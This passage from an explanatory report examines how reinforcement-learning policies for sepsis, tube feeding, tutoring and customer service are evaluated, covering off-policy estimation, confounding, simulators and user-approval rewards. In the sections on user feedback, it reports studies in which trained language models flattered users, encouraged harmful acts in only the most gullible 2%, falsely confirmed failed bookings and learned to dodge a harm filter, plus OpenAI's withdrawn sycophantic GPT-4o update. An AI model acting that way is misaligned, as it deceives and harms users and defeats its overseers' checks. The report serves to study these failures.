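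This works well for a single decision but less well for a sequence, because the factors multiply. Suppose the new policy recommends a single action at each of 18 decisions (three days of treatment in four-hour blocks), and doctors choose that action half the time. The chance that a patient's record matches the policy throughout is 1 in 2<sup>18</sup>, or 1 in 262,144. The AI Clinician, the RL policy for sepsis, was trained on 17,083 patients. With that many patients, the expected number of complete matches is 0.07.

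Most likely no record would match, and the formula would estimate the policy's value as zero, however good the policy was. If one record did match, its weight would be 262,144. If survival is worth 100 points and that patient survived, the policy's estimated value would be 262,144 × 100/17,083, or about 1,535 points, even though the highest possible value is 100.

The number of matches depends heavily on how closely the new policy follows current practice.

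| Decisions per patient | Expected matches if doctors agree 50% of the time | Expected matches if doctors agree 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,542 | 15,375 |
| 5 | 534 | 10,087 |
| 10 | 17 | 5,956 |
| 18 | 0.07 | 2,564 |

One way to limit the effect of large weights is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias. The AI Clinician's developers used this method, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

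Doubly robust estimation combines importance sampling with a model trained to predict how each patient would have fared under the new policy. The analyst compares the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes, gives more weight to errors in records where the treatment resembles what the new policy would choose, and uses the weighted errors to correct the estimate. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right, and it usually varies less than one from importance sampling alone. But if almost no records match the new policy, there is little data to correct the model's errors, and the estimate depends almost entirely on its predictions.

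Gottesman and colleagues used sepsis records to estimate the value of a learned policy. Using their model alone, they estimated about 70 points, although a value of 50 already meant that no patient would die. A doubly robust estimate was more realistic and put the learned policy ahead of the doctors. A weighted estimate that used no model did not show this advantage.

### Thousands of records, a few dozen patients

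The effective sample size tells a reader how much evidence is left after reweighting. A common formula is

(w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>)²/(w<sub>1</sub>² + … + w<sub>N</sub>²).

If 100 patients all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is 199²/10,099, or about 4, so the estimate is about as reliable as one from four patients.

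In the sepsis study, 3,855 patients were available for testing the learned policy, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay includes fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several actions some probability, so that more records can be used. A doctor would then see several recommended treatments and choose among them.

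Larger datasets have not removed the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates RL policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. For one policy, the evaluation included 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.2% of that number, when the commonly recommended minimum is 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The researchers had trained this policy with conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions with little support in the data, so caution during training did not guarantee a usable evaluation.

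### What the doctor saw and the record did not

Importance sampling requires the probability that each recorded action would be chosen. In the trial of toothbrushing prompts, software set those probabilities and stored them. In a hospital, analysts must estimate them from the recorded measurements, but doctors also act on factors that nobody records. If those factors also affect the outcome, they cause hidden confounding.

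A hypothetical drug lowers every patient's risk of death. Of 1,000 patients, half are mildly ill, with a risk of 10% without the drug and 8% with it. The other half are severely ill, with a risk of 50% without it and 40% with it. Doctors can tell the groups apart at the bedside and give the drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, but the records do not show which group each patient was in.

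In the records, 33.6% of patients who got the drug died, compared with 18% of those who did not. Importance sampling would therefore estimate that never giving the drug would lower mortality from the current 25.8% to 18%, but mortality would actually rise to 30%. More records of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Doubly robust estimation would also fail, because its model and its weights are both missing the same fact.

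No statistical test can show that the records contain every such fact, so Gottesman and colleagues say researchers must rely on people who know the disease. Zhao warns that agreement between several estimators is a useful check but does not show that their shared assumptions are true. The stroke study used this check with two estimators. Their results differed by 0.055 under the original reward, more than the 0.02 the researchers would accept. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the gap shrank to 0.007. The smaller gap is reassuring about the calculation, but the researchers could adjust only for what the registry had recorded.

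### The AI Clinician and its critics

Sepsis is the main cause of death in hospitals, and the best treatment is uncertain. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, based on the patient's measurements and other illnesses. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 dose combinations. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if she died.

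The team used the records to estimate how likely each dose combination was to move a patient from one state to another. An algorithm called policy iteration then chose the best dose for each state, recalculated the results of those choices, and repeated this until the choices stopped changing. The records cover 17,083 patients at about 14 blocks each, which gives roughly 246,000 decisions, or an average of only 13 for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and dose. The team excluded doses that doctors had rarely or never used in a given state.

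Off-policy evaluation gave the best AI policy a much higher value than the doctors' treatment. The team also tested the policy on records from a second, larger database supplied by Philips. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system had analysed the records of 96,000 patients, a figure that combines the two databases.

Others soon stated the claim more strongly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a review, describes mortality as significantly lower when prescribers "followed the AI Clinician's suggestions". But the doctors had treated these patients without the AI Clinician, so they could not have followed it. Their doses happened to be close to the ones it later recommended, and mortality may have been lower because those patients were easier to treat.

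Gottesman and colleagues had already tested this sort of comparison on similar sepsis data. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, and found that patients did best when the two agreed. But the plots had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and for vasopressors all three policies looked the same. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mainly recommends small doses will seem to match the doses that survivors received. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote this study.

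Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) disputed the claim in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that in most of the AI Clinician team's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They blamed importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to the hardest cases if the policy disagrees with the doctors on them, so those cases barely affect its score. They also objected to summarising patient data in four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one block, and the summary may then show a normal pressure together with a vasopressor, as if the drug had been given to treat normal pressure.

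Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. It recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this version used only a small fraction of the original data and a different model, so it could not show whether their results were reproducible. That is fair, and one patient is weak evidence anyway. They also explained that the no-drug policy did well because importance sampling evaluates it only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy did not share this bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave on average.

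This last reply does not answer the criticism. The team accepts that the estimate depends on which patients match the policy, and a policy can recommend more vasopressor overall but still match mostly short, uncomplicated stays. The team defended its choice of doses by noting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended one. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer did. At 5% agreement, only 1 patient in 400 would match at two decisions in a row. The safeguard excludes bizarre doses, but it leaves too few matching records to tell whether the ordinary ones are better.

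In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues were more modest than in their paper's title. They called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and stressed that they had evaluated it only on past records.

A later estimate for the same system gives another reason for doubt. While testing the AI Clinician for hazards, Festor and colleagues valued the original policy at 99.5 and the doctors' treatment at 0. If survival still counted as 100 and death as −100, a value of 99.5 means that at most 1 patient in 400 would die under the policy. A value of 0 means that half the doctors' patients died, but mortality in the original data was 22.5%. Readers can check this without understanding importance sampling, and should distrust an estimate that fails the check.

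In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) advise readers of reinforcement learning studies to ask whether the algorithm had every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future. They conclude that past records are most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

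When the AI Clinician was first announced, *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the team intended to trial it in UK hospitals. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation as ongoing. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment in sepsis is still retrospective and suited to generating hypotheses.

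### A feeding policy judged the same way

Researchers still make large claims from records alone. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an RL policy on records from 11,378 tube-fed intensive-care patients in Boston. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of four levels each for calories, protein and water. The reward is mainly for survival, with smaller amounts for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium in range. The paper estimates that mortality would be 18.8% under the policy, compared with 22.8% under the doctors.

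The policy is more cautious than the AI Clinician in some ways. The team used conservative Q-learning and compared the policy with four alternatives, including one based on feeding guidelines. They used a doubly robust method to estimate the policy's value in reward points. To convert this value into a death rate, they grouped the doctors' patients by predicted reward and counted the deaths in each group.

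That conversion is the weakest step, because patients with a high predicted reward were probably less ill to begin with. The method assigns DeepEN the death rate of such patients, which assumes that better feeding could turn a very sick person into a less sick one. Tan and colleagues report that randomised trials of more and less generous feeding have had mixed results, so a fall of 4 percentage points in the death rate from adjusting the feed would be remarkable.

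The published uncertainty is also too small. Counting deaths among the roughly 2,280 patients in the test set gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way, yet the paper reports a margin of 1.0 for a policy nobody has used. It does not report an effective sample size, although each patient had about 20 feeding decisions.

The result depends on how much weight the reward gives to blood measurements. With no weight on them, estimated mortality was 22.1%, barely better than the doctors' figure. It fell to 18.8% at the chosen weight and rose to 22.0% at the highest. The team tuned other settings on separate patients, but the 18.8% here is the same as the main test result. If the team used these figures to choose the weight, the test was not independent.

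Tan and colleagues also report that patients died more often when their feeding differed more from DeepEN's recommendations, even after adjustment for age, sex, weight and an organ failure score. Deaths were not associated with differences from a random policy, which supports DeepEN. However, patients died less often when their feeding differed more from a model of ordinary practice. If these associations showed which feeding was better, doctors should depart from their usual practice in any direction. More probably, the adjustment missed something about how ill the patients were.

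The researchers call for testing the policy in silent mode or simulation before it is used, and want doctors to keep the final decision. A silent trial would be a sensible next step, but it would not test the figure of 40 lives.

### Virtual patients and model pupils

A simulator can generate as many complete treatments as the developer likes, so it avoids the shortage of matching records. Gazi and colleagues describe one success, an RL system that learned to race cars entirely inside the video game Gran Turismo and then beat champion human players. But that system competed in the same game it had trained in, under the same rules. Tutoring systems and health apps rarely have a simulator that matches their real setting so closely, and Festor and colleagues say that no high-performance simulator exists for sepsis.

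The AI Clinician's developers tested their model of patients by generating 2.5 million virtual stays in which virtual doctors followed the real doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.5 blocks, against 14.4. These figures match closely, but they test the model only on the kind of treatment it was built from. A new policy puts patients in situations that the doctors mostly avoided, for which the model has little data.

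Education has a longer history of such simulations, because researchers have mathematical models of how pupils learn and forget. *Where's the Reward?* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2019) reviews experiments that compared RL policies for ordering lessons or exercises with other ways of ordering them. More than half found a significant advantage for RL. The policies did best when researchers constrained them with theories from psychology and the study of learning, which suggests that a good model of the pupil matters at least as much as the algorithm.

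The same three researchers had learned the danger of relying on one model from their own work on a fractions tutor. A new policy produced better results than the standard one in simulation, but the predicted gain did not appear with real pupils. In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), they propose simulating each policy under several models of learning, including models that were not used to design it.

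In an invented example, policy A raises test scores by 12 points under the model used to design it and by 1 under a second model, but lowers them by 4 under a third. Policy B raises them by 4, 3 and 2. A developer who used only the first model would choose A, though B is safer for real children. Comparing policies under several models still fails if all the models share a mistake. For instance, they may all be built on the assumption that a pupil who answers correctly was trying to learn, when she may have clicked through the hints until the answer appeared.

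### Simulated customers

Stored conversations have the same defect as hospital records. When T-Tech's team scored its RL-trained agent on old chats about the referral programme, the team could judge a single reply but could not continue the conversation, because the customer's next message in the record answered what somebody else had written. The team also could not tell from those chats whether the agent's answers would save customers from having to come back, and measured this only in the live test.

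A language model can fill the gap by playing the customer. *Screen Before You Serve* recommends this as a filter before live tests, and it works well for finding an agent that crashes, breaks a rule or promises a refund it cannot pay. Its value as evidence of safety depends on whether simulated customers behave like real ones in ways that affect the outcome, such as how readily they give up. Suppose a refund agent wrongly refuses 20% of valid claims the first time but pays if the customer asks again. If 10% of simulated customers give up after a refusal, 2% of valid claims will go unpaid in the test. If 40% of real customers give up, the true figure is 8%.

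Training can widen the gap between simulated and real customers. An agent rewarded by simulated customers will learn whatever satisfies them, including habits that irritate real people, and will then score well when tested on the same simulator. The developer should at least test with a different simulator, preferably one built on another company's model, although both models may simulate customers who are unrealistically polite.

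A company that already has live results can also check its simulator against them. In T-Tech's case, a useful simulator should predict the share of live conversations that the old scripted bot and the new agent each closed, and especially the gap between them, without being tuned to match those results. Success would justify using the simulator for the next small revision of the agent. It would be weaker evidence for using it to test an agent that handles debts, because customers in trouble write differently from customers asking about a bonus. Simulated patients require the same caution because they may describe their symptoms more clearly than real patients do.

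### Rejecting policies and choosing what to try

Records and simulators are better at exposing a bad policy than at proving a good one safe. Some faults are visible without estimating how well the policy would perform. Gottesman and colleagues found that a standard algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended an option that doctors had hardly tried. Any intensive-care doctor would reject that policy on reading it. Another policy, which controlled only whether to put patients on a ventilator, used ventilators too often because it had no other treatment to choose from. It stopped overusing them when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

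Another easy test is to train the policy again and see whether its advice changes. The same researchers sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The later policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. There is no reason to ask patients to try a policy whose advice depends this much on an arbitrary starting point.

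Records can help decide which of the surviving policies to test first. They are most useful for small changes. If a new policy differs from current practice at only one decision, and doctors already choose its option half the time, thousands of patients will match it, and the main remaining worry is confounding. Gottesman and colleagues write that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried", but they also consider it unethical to ignore data that could improve care. They are right that without learning from old records, researchers would often have less information when choosing treatments for a trial.

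Rejecting a policy can also be a mistake. In the invented drug example, a hospital relying on the records would withdraw a treatment that saves lives. Wrongly rejecting a new policy usually does less damage than wrongly accepting one, because patients keep their current treatment instead of being exposed to a new harm, so it makes sense to require much less evidence for rejection. But when doctors suspect that unrecorded severity explains a bad result, the hospital should start recording severity before it abandons the treatment.

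## Whether lay users can judge the help they get

A developer who doubts her records and simulators can ask the people the system serves for their opinions, which cost little to collect and arrive within seconds. Companies compare two versions of a chat agent by how many users liked each. They also use these opinions as a reward, training the next version to earn more approval. Both uses depend on people being able to tell good help from bad.

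### Good answers, poor decisions

In a randomised study, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the public to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms in medical scenarios and choose what to do about it. Some had help from a language model, a kind of system that developers commonly train with RLHF, and a control group did not.

Working alone, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, according to Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose a correct course of action in fewer than 44.2%. In at least 60% of cases, then, the model could identify the condition but the user did not. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* adds that the control group did just as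 well as the people using the models.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes gave them misleading or incorrect information. The first problem is especially hard for users to notice, because someone who leaves out a symptom still gets a sensible reply to what she wrote, and it may contain no hint that something is missing.

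The study also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations between models and simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do. This supports the suspicion that simulated patients describe their symptoms too clearly.

The participants were not ill, and a real patient knows more about her own pain than a scenario can tell her. She may also be frightened or in a hurry. The models in the study are older than today's, but newer models have a similar weakness. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases. In one, the patient writes that she is throwing up and that it may be food poisoning. She mentions only later that she has diabetes and skipped her insulin, which suggests a dangerous complication. All three models began with home care for an upset stomach, and none asked about long-term illness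 or regular medicines. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The patients followed scripts, so the study did not test what people would do with the advice.

Bean's study measured people's decisions, while *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) measured their opinions. It asked ten laypeople and five physicians to rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT rated highest for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. Ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 are a very small sample, but the ratings of only five physicians still showed clear differences. A company that relied on these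 lay ratings would have had no reason to choose the model that the physicians considered safest.

### What pupils believed they had learned

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each class practised in one of three ways. Some classes used only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but instructed it to give hints instead of answers and gave it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The researchers wrote prompts and did no RL training themselves, although OpenAI uses RLHF to train its chat models.

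The scores below are out of 100. They combine the textbook group's average with the effects estimated in an earlier version of the paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| What pupils believed, compared with the textbook group | | They had done no worse | They had done better |

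With GPT Base, practice scores were 48% higher than with the textbook, but exam scores were 17% lower. Based on the published standard error, the true exam loss was probably between 1 and 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no clear difference to exam scores.

Pupils were too optimistic about both tools. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. They were right that GPT Tutor was better, so a company could use pupils' opinions to choose between versions of its tutor, but it might never discover that neither version beats a textbook. Practice scores are even more misleading as a reward, because a policy trained to raise them would replace the textbook with GPT Base and lower exam results.

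GPT Base was also right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. But pupils did not do clearly worse on exam questions when it had been less reliable on the matching practice problem, so its errors do not seem to be the main cause. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used it as a crutch. Dolan (2026) explains in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that most pupils simply asked for the answer.

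The experiment covered one subject in one school and measured learning only at the end of each session. It also does not separate the benefit of hints from that of giving the model the correct solutions. Other research suggests that harm is not inevitable. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect of language models on learning in two laboratory experiments, because the effect depended on how students used them. But pupils who misjudge what they have learned are less able to choose the use that helps them learn.

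### How approval becomes flattery

When a developer trains a model on user approval, even a small bias in users' judgement can have a large effect. Suppose a user asks the model about her business plan. The model can praise the plan or point out its main flaw, and users give a thumbs-up to praise slightly more often. Training then makes praise more likely, even if nobody wants a flattering model. If the developer repeats the process with feedback on the new version, praise becomes more likely still.

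With RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the user's message, y is a reply, π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the odds of praise over criticism by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards.

Suppose the starting model praises the plan 5% of the time, and users approve of praise 80% of the time and of criticism 70% of the time. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of praise by about 7, and the model praises the plan 28% of the time. If β is 0.02, training multiplies the odds by 148, and the model praises the plan 89% of the time. The ten-point difference in approval could come from one user in ten, while the other nine judge fairly and like both replies equally.

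The formula also shows how a model can come to treat some people worse than others. The message x often contains clues about who is writing. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% are easily led, and approve of honest advice 40% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. If the model has to treat everyone alike, it does best by being honest, with an approval rate of 79.2%. If it can recognise the 2%, it can raise the rate to 80.2% by giving harmful encouragement only to them, and this version would look like an improvement in an A/B test.

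### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones. They used KTO, which trains a model directly on approval and disapproval without a separate reward model, as a stand-in for more powerful forms of RL.

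The simulated users approved of some things they should not have, and the model learned to supply them within a few rounds.

- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks and made them more likely to do it.
- When users raised political topics, it agreed strongly with their views, however extreme.
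- When a flight booking failed, it often told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

Not everyone who confides in a chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users who would. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged only them to take drugs and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not explicitly say that these users were gullible.

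Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. In the 2% experiment, the trained model scored no differently from the original. When the team had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a user who asked for an explanation would probably have found it reassuring.

These experiments show what training can do when feedback is flawed, but not how often real users give such feedback, because the team programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The team also admits that one of the four settings was unrealistic. Most of the tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, although harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion. The 2% result is still worrying for services with millions of users, because it means that having mostly sensible users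 does not protect the few who are not.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a live update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after including users' approval in the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates its chat models by RL, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

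OpenAI believes the ratings and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

It is clearer that the checks failed. OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users. It completed the launch on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on the Monday.

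The A/B test could not have been an independent check, because it measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had been trained to earn. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were better. OpenAI now says that it will test for flattery before each launch and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking the launch, even when A/B tests look good. The second promise matters more, because the next fault may be one that no test covers.

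In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so an update that harmed only 2% of them would harm 10 million.

### Satisfied customers and solved problems

Customer service companies rarely know directly whether they have solved a customer's problem. They usually rely on a satisfaction score at the end of the chat and on the share of conversations that close without a human agent. Both measures can improve while the service gets worse, and Williams and colleagues' booking experiment shows how. The simulated customers could not see that the booking had failed, so a false confirmation pleased them. A real customer would discover the failure at the airport, long after rating the chat.

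Suppose two agents each serve 1,000 customers. Agent A solves 600 problems, wrongly tells 300 customers that their problem is solved, and passes 100 to staff. Agent B solves 700 and passes the other 300 to staff. Customers are satisfied if they believe the agent has solved their problem, and staff solve every case they receive.

| Number of customers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation closed without a human | 900 | 700 |
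| Satisfied at the end of the chat with the agent | 900 | 700 |
| Problem solved a week later | 700 | 1,000 |

A company that trained on either of the first two measures would get more agents like A.

Real services show milder versions of this gap. In the Alibaba trial, an AI assistant for staff slightly raised customers' ratings but did not reduce repeat contacts. T-Tech's RL-trained agent closed more conversations than the old bot, and fewer customers came back, but these figures do not show how many of the additional closed conversations solved the customer's problem. Return visits are also an imperfect measure, because customers who have given up don't come back either. The company has to contact a random sample of customers to find the ones who gave up.

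### Later outcomes and expert scores

The most direct remedy is to wait and base the reward on the outcome. A booking agent could earn its reward when the airline issues the ticket, so it would gain nothing from a false confirmation. A tutor could earn its reward when the pupil passes a test without help.

Waiting for later outcomes slows training and makes the data noisier. If a new agent raises the share of problems solved from 60% to 65%, a company needs about 1,500 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level. A large retailer serves that many in a morning, but a clinic may not see that many patients in a year. People also drop out, and those the system served worst may be the least likely to answer a survey. A patient's outcome may depend more on her illness than on what the model wrote. Later outcomes therefore work best where a company can observe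 them in its own records, as with refunds and bookings.

Experts can judge an answer immediately, usually with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must cover. The physicians who rated the three chatbots noticed differences that laypeople missed, and OpenAI's testers noticed a fault that its users had liked. But experts who score only the model's answers can miss the problem Bean and colleagues found. When given the full facts, the models in that study identified the condition 94.9% of the time, so most experts would probably have passed them.

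A rubric should therefore cover the whole conversation. Hua and colleagues score whether the model obtained the facts that mattered, corrected a dangerous plan, recommended the right urgency, and gave the patient a summary she could read to a clinician. Even this rubric needs to be applied to conversations with real patients, because they can give misleading answers to good questions.

### Harm scores and missing facts

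Another remedy is to score harm separately from approval, as HC-RLHF does with its cost model. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes this for apps that support people with depression or addiction. The reward combines engagement with how well an action suits the user's emotional state, and subtracts a penalty for safety violations. The paper also uses constrained optimisation to keep emotional and ethical costs below a limit.

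The proposal has not been tested in experiments, and giving the policy an estimate of the user's emotional state could make matters worse. The estimate, based on her words or tone of voice, is meant to help the policy avoid upsetting her. But in Williams and colleagues' experiments, clues about users' character allowed the model to single out the vulnerable ones. If the policy is also rewarded for engagement, it could learn that lonely users are the easiest to keep talking. Whether it did so would depend on how reliably the cost function counted this as harm. A limit on average harm could also miss a model that harms only the susceptible 2%, and a developer can set a separate limit for vulnerable users only if she knows who they are.

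Williams and colleagues tried a related safeguard, in which a second language model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often reduced harm, but the trained model learned to exploit what the judge missed. In the booking experiment, it stopped falsely claiming success and began to discourage customers from booking, which is harder to detect than a lie. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have thought it had worked.

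Harm scores are still useful because they catch blatant cases that approval alone misses. But developers should treat the score as another target that the model may learn to game, and have people read a sample of the conversations that passed.

Some failures come from missing facts, which a system can ask for. Hua and colleagues repeated their 12 scripted conversations, this time instructing the models to ask the most important questions before giving any advice. First replies that gave self-care advice too early fell from 9 to 0, and conversations that included a summary for a clinician rose from 0 to 10. Part of this gain arose because the scoring rubric matched the steps of the instruction. The instruction also did not ensure that the models asked the right question. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines at the start.

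Users may not value the questions an assistant asks to understand their situation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Wayfinding AI, which asks users for context while it answers their health questions. People in the United States compared it with an ordinary chatbot, using their own questions. The ordinary chatbot asked nothing in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for Wayfinding AI. Users preferred Wayfinding AI in some respects, but they were neutral about its ease of use, its efficiency, whether it helped them reach their goal, and which of the two they would choose next time. If such questions prevent a missed emergency once in a thousand conversations, the other 999 users see only the extra effort, so ratings would give a company little reason to keep the questions.

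### What users know better than experts

Defenders of user feedback can reply that people know their own aims better than experts do. A patient knows whether she would accept more pain for a clearer head, and a customer knows whether she wants a refund or a replacement. An expert's rubric may omit or override these preferences. Experts can also misjudge what other people will understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had rated them as more accurate and complete. A model trained only on physicians' scores might therefore give accurate, complete answers that patients cannot follow.

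Users are worth asking about the things they can judge, such as whether they understood an answer, whether it addressed their question, and whether the agent was rude. They usually do not know whether a diagnosis was correct or whether they will remember a method next week. A single thumbs-up combines all of these judgments, so the developer cannot tell which one prompted it.

The argument is weaker when the system can change what people want. In the experiment with undecided users, the model made them more likely to do something harmful, and the simulated users who went ahead then rated the conversation more highly. The advice had partly shaped the ratings used to judge it. A developer can reduce this problem by asking people what they want before the conversation starts and checking later whether they got it. If someone tells an app that she wants to stop drinking, whether she stops is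 a better measure of success than any rating she gives when she wants the app to approve another drink.

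## How much evidence is enough, and whether it survives an update

Suppose a developer checks what happened to a sample of users and finds no failures. She still has to decide whether the sample was large enough, what failure rate people should have to accept, and whether the result will hold after the next update.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

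(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. She needs about 30,000 clean cases to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

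A single failure makes the test much longer. The table gives approximate numbers for 95% confidence.

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to support 1% | Cases needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 105,000 |

An acceptable system can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 300 cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 1,300. It is better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures, and to set its size before testing begins.

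The limit also depends on what the developer counts as a case. Thirty scripted customers who each talk to an agent ten times produce 300 conversations but only 30 different problems, so the limit on the failure rate for new problems is about 10%. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Success on average and success every time

If a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9<sup>8</sup>). Over 30 daily decisions about the same patient, it has a 4% chance of never failing.

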